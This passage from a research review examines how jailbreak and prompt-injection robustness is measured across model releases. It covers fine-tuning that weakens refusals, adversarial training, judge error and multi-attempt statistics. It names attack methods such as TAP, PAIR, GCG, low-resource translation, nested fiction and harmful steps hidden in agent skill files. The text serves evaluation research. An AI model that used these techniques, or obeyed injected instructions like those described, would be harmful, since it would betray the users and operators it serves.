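Retraining all the weights did more damage. All 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that the researchers retrained this way became at least 10 points worse, and they answered between 41% and 84% of the harmful requests. In a set of LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusals, the share of harmful requests answered had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after one eighth of the training.

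The effect depended on the type of training data. Training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful requests answered in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions usually changed that share by only a few points. The exception was OLMo 2, whose share rose by 23 to 35 points after training on maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

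*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B. But in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the same model still refused almost everything after training on that dataset. Differences in the training settings or the safety tests may explain the disagreement. A customer can't assume that a dataset is safe just because it did no harm in someone else's experiment.

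These results apply most directly to companies that customise a model. Cao and colleagues used no safety examples in training, but a developer preparing a new release can include them. They also sent only plain requests, so they measured the loss of refusals rather than resistance to jailbreaks. But an attacker has little need for a jailbreak if the model already answers undisguised harmful requests.

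### Adversarial training from release to release

Developers try to increase robustness through adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks and examples of safe behaviour. Google DeepMind's account of the upgrade from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 shows how much the measured benefit depends on the test. Shi and colleagues used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful prompt injections, paired them with responses that carried out the user's original request, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They also applied reinforcement learning.

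When 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 were replayed, the success rate fell from 92% before adversarial training to 18% after it, even though the prompts involved tools that were not part of that training. Fresh attacks on each version gave less favourable results.

| Fresh attack method | Email tool (used in training) | Calendar tool (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
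| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

On average, the success rate of fresh attacks fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller improvement than in the replay, and TAP still worked almost every time on the calendar tool. Gemini 2.5 resisted Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens, far better than it resisted the two methods that write in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues think the new model's greater ability probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language, which offset some of the benefit of the training.

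Adding a simple warning to the prompt did more against TAP than the upgrade had. When Google told the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with people they trust.

OpenAI has published results over more releases. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model of the same name, which OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models so that each side had to keep improving. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every main model since GPT-5.2. When GPT-Red generated new attacks against each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, its success rate fell with every release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI used the same attacker throughout, so a change of attacker can't explain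 the trend, as it might in Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The comparison still favours GPT-5.6 because it was trained on GPT-Red's own attacks, while earlier models were trained on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors. To check whether the training worked more generally, OpenAI held back from training the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, several datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

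Results from outside OpenAI suggest a smaller gain. In Anthropic's July system card, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark's rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but if GPT-5.6 had become much more robust to prompt injection in general, it should have clearly improved on this benchmark too.

Meta also reported better resistance to prompt injection in Muse Spark 1.3, but *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that training an automated attacker against version 1.2 also made it more effective against version 1.3.

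Repeated adversarial training could also reopen old weaknesses if each round concentrates on the latest attacks. *CoER* (2026), which trains a model and its attackers together, tested for this by running four attackers saved earlier in training against the finished model. Each attacker made two attempts at each of 1,187 cases. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 4.97% of cases, the lowest rate among the defences tested. Developers could run the same check at each release if they saved their old attackers as well as the attacks.

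### What causes the losses

Chance in training can cause flips on its own. Yan and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting values, and the networks disagreed on one image in ten. When Cao and colleagues repeated training with the same model and data, the share of harmful requests that the resulting versions answered differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A developer who retrains a model once and sees a 10-point loss in robustness can't tell whether the new data or chance caused it.

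Forgetting is a more specific explanation, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier about the difference between harmful and harmless requests. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes forgetting from update regression, which concerns how a model performs on the same task after an update.

To test this explanation, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from each original model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, however, the separation between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the other versions.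 The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

The models therefore still had the information that a request was harmful, which is strong evidence against simple forgetting. The classifier did less well on requests from other sources, but most of the separation remained. The experiment doesn't establish what weakened the refusals. A classifier can find information that the model no longer uses, and the change just before the answer may accompany the loss of refusals without causing it. Researchers could test for causation by restoring the original internal state at that point and checking whether the refusals return.

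Another possible cause is that training on thousands of helpful answers strengthens a general habit of answering, which conflicts with refusing. This fits the findings that general instructions had a greater effect than maths problems and that Fable 5.1 complied more often with plain harmful requests. But the datasets also differ in subject, length and style, and Cao and colleagues did not separate these factors. A cleaner experiment would use the same questions each time and vary only how compliant the example answers are.

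The conflict is avoidable, at least for prompt injection. After adversarial training, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences.

There are more direct experiments on defences that fit known attacks too closely. *CoER* compares a model that learned from fixed attacks with one that learned from attackers that had evolved along with it, using the same training method, amount of data and number of updates. The model trained with evolving attackers scored 10.36 points higher for completing tasks safely under adaptive attack, with almost no difference on ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a smaller GPT-5 model and found that training against an attacker that kept learning made the model more robust on held-out tests than training against a fixed one.

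However, training on newly generated attacks doesn't always work better than training on fixed ones. In *SecPO* (2026), attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after training on attacks optimised afresh for each example, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed attacks. The fresh attacks directly altered the model's numerical representation of the text, so they may have prepared it poorly for written attacks. Optimising the fresh attacks for longer lowered the success rate.

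Fitting a model closely to known attacks explains why an update looks better when tested with replayed attacks than with fresh ones, but it doesn't by itself explain negative flips, where the new version fails against attacks the old one blocked. Gemini 2.0 had no resistance to TAP on the calendar tool, so Gemini 2.5 could not have lost any there. To show that retraining destroyed existing robustness, a tester needs attacks that the old version reliably blocked, and a second copy of the old version that received the same amount of training without the suspected cause.

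## How the judge, the number of attempts and the success rule move the result

An attack success rate (ASR) can change even when the model and the attacks stay the same. Mitra's rates for Gemma fell by half to two thirds once harmless answers no longer counted as successes, and Franco's ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on how many of five judges had to agree. The number of attempts affects the ASR at least as much. A tester who changes the judge, the success rule or the number of attempts between versions can create a false trend, and even an unchanged judge can distort a trend.

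### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a failure of coherence is a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The developers of Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG. But they drew 392 responses to each request with Generation Exploitation and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. If each response has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate of a single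 response stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings that Generation Exploitation varies, so much of the method's apparent advantage came from the extra tries.

Repeating a plain harmful request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent such requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier JailbreakRadar benchmark scored 88% on the same model and requests, although with a different judge.

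Chouldechova and colleagues also use JailbreakRadar as their example of poor validity. Its 160 supposedly harmful requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, they found only one where answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A new version that answers more of these requests will have a higher ASR without being less safe. Liu and colleagues took their judge's prompt from this benchmark and seem to have used about 160 requests, so their comparison of GPT and Llama versions may have the same problem.

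Keeping the test identical doesn't guarantee validity either, because a developer may have trained the new version on the test's own requests.

### Keyword rules and model judges

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and any response without one counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this rule with two model judges. One was a classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The other was Qwen3-30B, following the written instructions of the StrongREJECT judge, which scores a response as:

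score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625, and any score above 0.5 counts as a success.

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests per model. The table gives averages over the three models for five of the attacks.

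| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and last when Qwen3 is the judge. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses count as successes under the keyword rule because they contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

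Which model judge is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier gave translation a far higher success rate than Qwen3 did, but it counted no successes for DeepInception. Qwen3's ranking is less reliable because Qwen3 also generated the persuasive requests it ranked highest. The researchers did not systematically check Qwen3's verdicts against human labels, and they ran the experiment only once.

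For tracking robustness, the ranking of models matters more than the ranking of attacks, and the judges agreed more on the ranking of models. Averaged over all eight attacks, Vicuna was the easiest to break and Llama 2 the hardest under every judge. But Vicuna's average success rate was about twice Llama 2's under the keyword rule and the classifier, and nearly five times as high under Qwen3. With only one attack, even the order could change. For PAIR, the success rate was 60% on Llama 2 and 44% on Vicuna according to the classifier, but 8% and 34% according to Qwen3. A tester relying on an imperfect judge is therefore safer averaging over several kinds of attack.

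Comparison with human labels shows how large a judge's errors can be. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing judging methods on their 330 labelled responses, of which 73 (22.1%) were real successes. The final column below, calculated from their figures, gives the ASR each judge would have reported.

| Judging method | Real successes detected | Reported successes that were real | ASR it would report |
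|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 23.6% | 92% |
| PastTense | 75.3% | 39.9% | 42% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 84.9% | 53.5% | 35% |
| HarmBench, prompted model | 80.8% | 52.7% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | 25.7% | 69.2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard with keyword filter | 0% | – | 0% |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 93.2% | 22% |

The same responses would produce an ASR anywhere from 0% to 92%. Judges are usually rated by accuracy, which does not show these differences. The Llama Guard method labelled every response a failure, yet it was 77.9% accurate, better than several of the others, because 77.9% of the responses were failures.

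These judges would disagree less on ordinary test results, which include obvious refusals. The labels also follow the researchers' strict definition of success, which favours JailMeter, the judge they built around that definition. Still, StrongREJECT's low detection rate is a reason not to treat the 2.7% for translation attacks as the true figure, since it may have missed real successes.

### From one attempt to many

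Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the chance of success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective.

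Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 can be used to test the formula. Anthropic reported results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which it later retired. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is somewhat too high, and 99% after a hundred, which is far too high.

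The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. Early attempts break the easy scenarios, so later attempts can add new successes only among the harder ones. An average of 4.7% may combine scenarios where attacks often work with others where they never do. For any such mixture, putting the average into the formula overstates the success rate after several attempts.

A simple mixture model fits the Opus 4.5 results well. If attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in the rest, the average success rate is 4.7% for one attempt and 63% after a hundred. The model was fitted to those two published figures, so only the result for ten attempts tests it. It predicts 34.0% for ten attempts, very close to the published 33.6%.

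The same approach works less well for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose rates Willison records as 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%. A smoother spread of difficulty fits that model better. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β, for probabilities between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the success rate after k attempts is k / (k + β), so the rate for one attempt determines β. β is 7 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 20.3 for Opus 4.5.

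| | Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | Gemini 3 Pro, 10 attempts | Gemini 3 Pro, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 33.6% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 92.0% |
| Same chance in every scenario | 38.2% | 99.2% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Some scenarios never broken, the rest equal | 34.0% | 63.0% (fitted) | 70.6% | 92.0% (fitted) |
| Smooth spread, α = 1 | 33.0% | 83.1% | 58.8% | 93.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the smooth spread is accurate at ten attempts but 20 points too high at a hundred, so no single curve can convert success rates from one number of attempts to another for every model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar problem with jailbreaks. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others rarely or never, a pattern that a single Beta distribution can't represent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the Beta model, so estimates for more attempts than a tester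 made are uncertain.

### How the attempt budget changes a comparison

An update can make a model safer against an attacker who tries once but much less safe against one who keeps trying. Suppose attacks on the old version succeed half the time in 20% of scenarios and never in the rest, while attacks on the new version succeed 3% of the time in every scenario. With one attempt per scenario, the update lowers the ASR from 10% to 3%. With a hundred, the update raises it from 20% to 95%.

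Anthropic's tests show a milder version of this effect. In coding tasks with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% against Opus 4.5, a 59-fold difference. With 200 attempts per scenario, the rates were 70% and 10%, a sevenfold difference. In computer use, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt against Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate after 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The percentages fit a test with 14 scenarios, so the rise probably comes from one additional successful scenario. Still, the safeguards gave no measurable protection against an attacker who made 200 attempts.

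The attacker in those tests also adjusted its attacks as it went, so the attempts were not independent. Learning from failures can make later attempts more likely to succeed, which is another reason not to calculate a 200-attempt success rate from a single-attempt one.

The way testers allocate attempts also affects which attack succeeds more often. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave DeepInception one response per request and the rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, and DeepInception had 32%. They then allowed DeepInception five responses and rewriting one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's rate rose to 66%, and rewriting's fell to 16%. The change reduced rewriting's starting points as well as its attempts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses. Still, a tester who runs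 fewer searches on a new version to save money could mistake the resulting drop in attack success for better robustness.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 responses is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. That would be the expected ASR of a model that never produced anything harmful.

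Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B a hundred times each. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges, but with a hundred it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One author read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, which suggests that most of Qwen3's successes were real and that more than half of the keyword rule's were not. Some of the responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request.

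### What counts as an attempt and as a success

In its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment. As in its later browser tests, it reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with its newest ones. The 63% on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark is the share of scenarios broken within 100 attempts, so it can't be compared with these rates.

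The browser rates also include only attacks that the model encountered, so a model does not score better by never reaching the page with the hidden instruction. But a new version that navigates differently encounters different attacks, and that alone may change its rate. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed almost no successes but sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so an unknown part of the 1.4% may be judging error.

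Tests of agents must also specify how far an attack has to get to count as a success. The often-quoted rate of 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, counts cases where the agent took an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal. Attackers achieved the whole goal in 0% to 17% of cases, depending on the model. An agent can start to obey a hidden instruction and then fail because the task is too hard for it. A more capable successor might complete the task, so the rate of completed attacks could rise even if the rate of intermediate steps stayed the same.

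### An audit of tests on computer-using agents

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) checked whether outsiders could still reproduce the main results of six studies of agents that operate a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The audit covers three benchmarks (WASP, TRAP and RedTeamCUA), two automated attackers (RL-Hammer and MUZZLE) and a study of malicious pop-ups.

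| Study | Main published rate | Models attacked | Attack text released | Reproducible in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98%; 26% | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Only with its attacking model |
| WASP | 58.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No |
| TRAP | 25% on average | Six models | No | Partly |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9%; 60% | Claude Sonnet 3.7; Sonnet 4.5 | No | No |
| MUZZLE | – | Several | No | Partly |
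| Pop-ups | 86% | GPT-4o | Partly | Partly |

Attack success rates differ widely between studies, even for the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate is 26% in RL-Hammer and 58.3% in WASP, while GPT-5's is 13% in TRAP and 72% in RL-Hammer. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate in RL-Hammer with GPT-5's in TRAP would suggest that attacks became half as successful on the newer model, falling from 26% to 13%. Using WASP for the older model and RL-Hammer for the newer one would instead suggest a rise from 58.3% to 72%.

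None of the six results is fully reproducible. Saban concludes that four of the studies combine retired models with unreleased attack text, but this count seems too high. Saban reports that some of the models in TRAP and MUZZLE were still available, and is inconsistent about whether both models in RedTeamCUA were. Only WASP clearly meets both conditions. Missing attack text is the more widespread problem, since none of the six studies released all of it.

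Saban then wrote new attacks by hand from the published descriptions and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None succeeded in 140 multi-step browser runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. The count excludes a banking task with an outdated answer key. Including it would change the count to 2 successes in 158 runs.

This doesn't refute the earlier rates, because both the models and the wording of the attacks had changed. Saban thinks the wording explains most of the gap, since methods such as RL-Hammer train a model to find phrasings that people are unlikely to write. The handwritten attacks' failure in every multi-step run on Sonnet 4 supports this view, because Sonnet 4 is older than Sonnet 4.5, which RedTeamCUA broke 60% of the time. However, those two tests used different tasks. An inexpensive automated attacker with five tries per case also failed against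 the newer models, but this is weak evidence about attackers with larger budgets.

The same two models did much worse as coding agents. Saban hid harmful steps in skill files, instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The most effective file succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6, and another succeeded in 79 of 100 runs on GPT-5.4. The average success rate across the files tried on each model was 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% for GPT-5.4.

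The two tests used different judges, although Saban says that only the setting differed and attributes the contrast to safety training that concentrates on browsers. A program checked the browser runs for specific actions and marker text, while a language model judged the coding runs. That model agreed with human labels at least 90% of the time in a small check, so its errors can't explain a gap between 0% and 100%. Differences in the attacks might explain more of the gap, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill file but has no such reason to obey a web page.

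Saban also cites Anthropic's finding that the success rate of browser attacks fell from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6, and argues that the improvement did not extend to coding. The coding results show that Sonnet 4.6 was vulnerable, but they can't show whether it improved, because Saban did not run the coding attacks on Sonnet 4.5.

A developer's own tests can show the opposite contrast, with coding as the safer setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 coding attempts, but that 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts when the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 4.5, no attacks succeeded within the same number of attempts. The increase may reflect stronger attacks as well as changes in the model, because Anthropic had responded to the earlier result by promising stronger attacks in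 future tests.

### How judging errors bend a trend

Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The reported rate is then:

reported ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

If t and f are the same for both versions, the reported change is (t − f) times the true change. A judge that does better than chance therefore gets the direction right on average but understates the size. On Huang and colleagues' 330 responses, the prompted HarmBench judge had a t of about 0.81 and an f of about 0.21, so a true fall of 10 points would be reported as 6. With JailbreakRadar's judge, whose values were about 0.99 and 0.91, the same fall would be reported as less than one point. On an ordinary mixture with many plain refusals, f would be lower, so the reported change would be closer to the true one.

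When the judge's error rates differ between versions, even the direction of the measured change in ASR becomes unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attacks break 50% of the time. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Checking only that the judge is equally accurate on both versions would not reveal this difference.

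An update can easily change a judge's error rates by changing how the model declines requests. Some developers now train models to give a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal, and a judge may mistake such an answer for compliance. Suppose the true ASR falls from 10% to 5% and the judge detects 90% of real successes on both versions. If the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10% because the new version writes longer, more helpful refusals, the reported ASR rises from 10.8% to 14.0%, and the tester would report a regression even though the true ASR halved.

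Similar problems have occurred with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. A customer moving from Haiku to Sonnet would have seen robustness get worse under the rule-based judge and much better under the ChatGPT judge. Labelling a sample of responses from each version by hand would reveal such differences in judge error.

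A judge's false alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose that, for both versions of a model, the judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones. If the true ASR falls tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, the measured ASR falls only from 6.4% to 2.4%. About four fifths of the successes reported for the new version would be mistakes, and a model that no attack could break would still have a measured ASR of 2%.

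## Why some models are more robust than others

Some models are harder to break than others, even when testers use the same scenarios, judges and success rule for all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's general ability was only weakly related to its robustness.

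Researchers often use "architecture" as a catch-all for whatever causes such gaps. Strictly, it means the network's design: how many weights it has, whether every token passes through all of them, and whether it accepts images. Other possible causes are the model's training, how long it reasons before answering, and the filters around it. The competition's results can't separate the effects of these causes, because the 13 models differed in several of these ways at once. For example, Dziemian and colleagues turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

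### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested how size affects robustness in two model families. The ten Pythia models have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and their developers trained them all on the same text in the same way, so they differ almost only in size. The Qwen2.5 models have between 500 million and 14 billion weights and are more capable, but Alibaba has not released their training data.

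The researchers turned these models into classifiers by training each one on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were to recognise spam, judge film reviews, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, check whether two passwords match, and decide which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained as assistants had to refuse harmful requests.

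All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. Random Token chooses the tokens at random, GCG tunes them using the model's weights, and BEAST tunes them without access to the weights. Howe and colleagues counted only items the model had handled correctly before the attack, because a mistake on any other item might reflect a lack of ability.

Larger classifiers were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked better against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. The larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

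Chance in pretraining affected robustness about as much as model size did. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested classifiers made from copies of one Pythia model saved at different points in the last tenth of its pretraining. These classifiers varied in robustness at least as much as models that differed tenfold in size.

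### Computing power for attack and defence

The attacker's computing budget had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly with the computing power spent on each item, roughly following this formula:

log₁₀[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = a × log₁₀(C) + b

Here C is the computation used for the attack as a fraction of the amount used to pretrain the model, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. If a is 0.5 and the ASR is 10%, the odds of success are 1 to 9. Ten times as much computation multiplies those odds by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, which raises the ASR to 26%. In the GCG tests on Pythia, the value of a clearly fell as the models got larger on two of the six tasks and barely changed on three others.

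Size helped more consistently once the researchers added adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing power in total because each round required much more. In the 2024 experiments, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million weights produced better robustness than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less computing power. A larger model therefore helps a developer who has few examples of attacks, but a developer short of computing power may do better with a smaller one.

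Larger models also generalised better. After training against strings at the end of the input, they resisted strings placed 90% of the way through much better than small models did, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

The attacker had the advantage at every model size. When the developer doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by less than doubling its own. As models grew, attacks needed more computing power relative to training, so Howe and colleagues suggest that the developer could eventually gain the advantage. This would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

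### Size in newer models

Pythia dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and most of the tests used classifiers rather than chatbots. On the refusal task, the larger Qwen2.5 assistants were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to larger models learning more from safety training. But *JailBound* (2026), which used a different kind of attack, reports that the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 and 12-billion-weight Gemma models were each easier to jailbreak than both smaller and larger models in the same series.

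Robustness does not clearly follow size across model families either. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion weights and about 18% of the time on two with 8 billion, but 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) concludes from 40 models that the effort needed to break a model depends more on its safety training than on its size. All these results come from finished models, whose developers may have trained each size differently.

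### When inability looks like robustness

Size also affects whether a model can do what an attack asks. As Huang and colleagues found, a small model may go along with a jailbreak but lose track of its instructions. As a simplification:

ASR = share of attacks the model goes along with × share of those it can carry out

Suppose a small model complies with 60% of attacks but can carry out only 20% of those, while a large model complies with 20% and can carry out 90% of those. The small model's attack success rate (ASR) is 12% and the large model's is 18%. A developer who upgrades from the small model to the large one would see the ASR rise even though the new model refuses twice as often.

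*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect within single models. In some tests, attacks on OpenAI's o1 models at first worked more often as the models reasoned for longer, probably because the models needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

Missing answers can also be mistaken for refusals. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent 1,200 harmful requests to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave a final answer only 63.8% of the time. Of those answers, 18.3% were harmful. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower that rate to 11.7%, although the model did not refuse those requests.

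Recording refusals separately from harmful answers reveals only part of the problem, because a garbled reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Testers can also put a harmless request in the same disguise. If the model can't answer that either, its failure on the harmful version is weak evidence of how well its safeguards work. The harmless twins that Feng and colleagues wrote for coding agents use the same idea.

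### Training with the architecture held fixed

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared models with the same architecture. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, three models per collection. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

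| What two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Prompts that reliably break one and also the other | Best attack template is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

Which jailbreaks work therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same starting values and data order, small hardware and software differences were enough to lower the correlation to 0.844.

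The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in how often they break, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise, and the one for data could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. The study also can't show how much the method of safety training matters, because it used the same method for all 150 models.

The results suggest another reason why replayed attacks often fail on a new version. If the developer has pretrained a new model, many old jailbreaks may stop working simply because the model comes from a different training run, but more should still work if the developer has only repeated the safety training on the same base model. Larger models may behave differently, and a real update changes more than the order of the training examples.

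Later training can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. Latif and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, all with the same architecture. On one benchmark, the base model gave harmful answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 3.0% after the first stage of training as an assistant and 3.9% for the finished assistant. A version trained from the base by reinforcement learning on general tasks reached 55.7%. Architecture can't explain these differences, but the versions differ in both their data and their training objectives, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

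### Time spent reasoning

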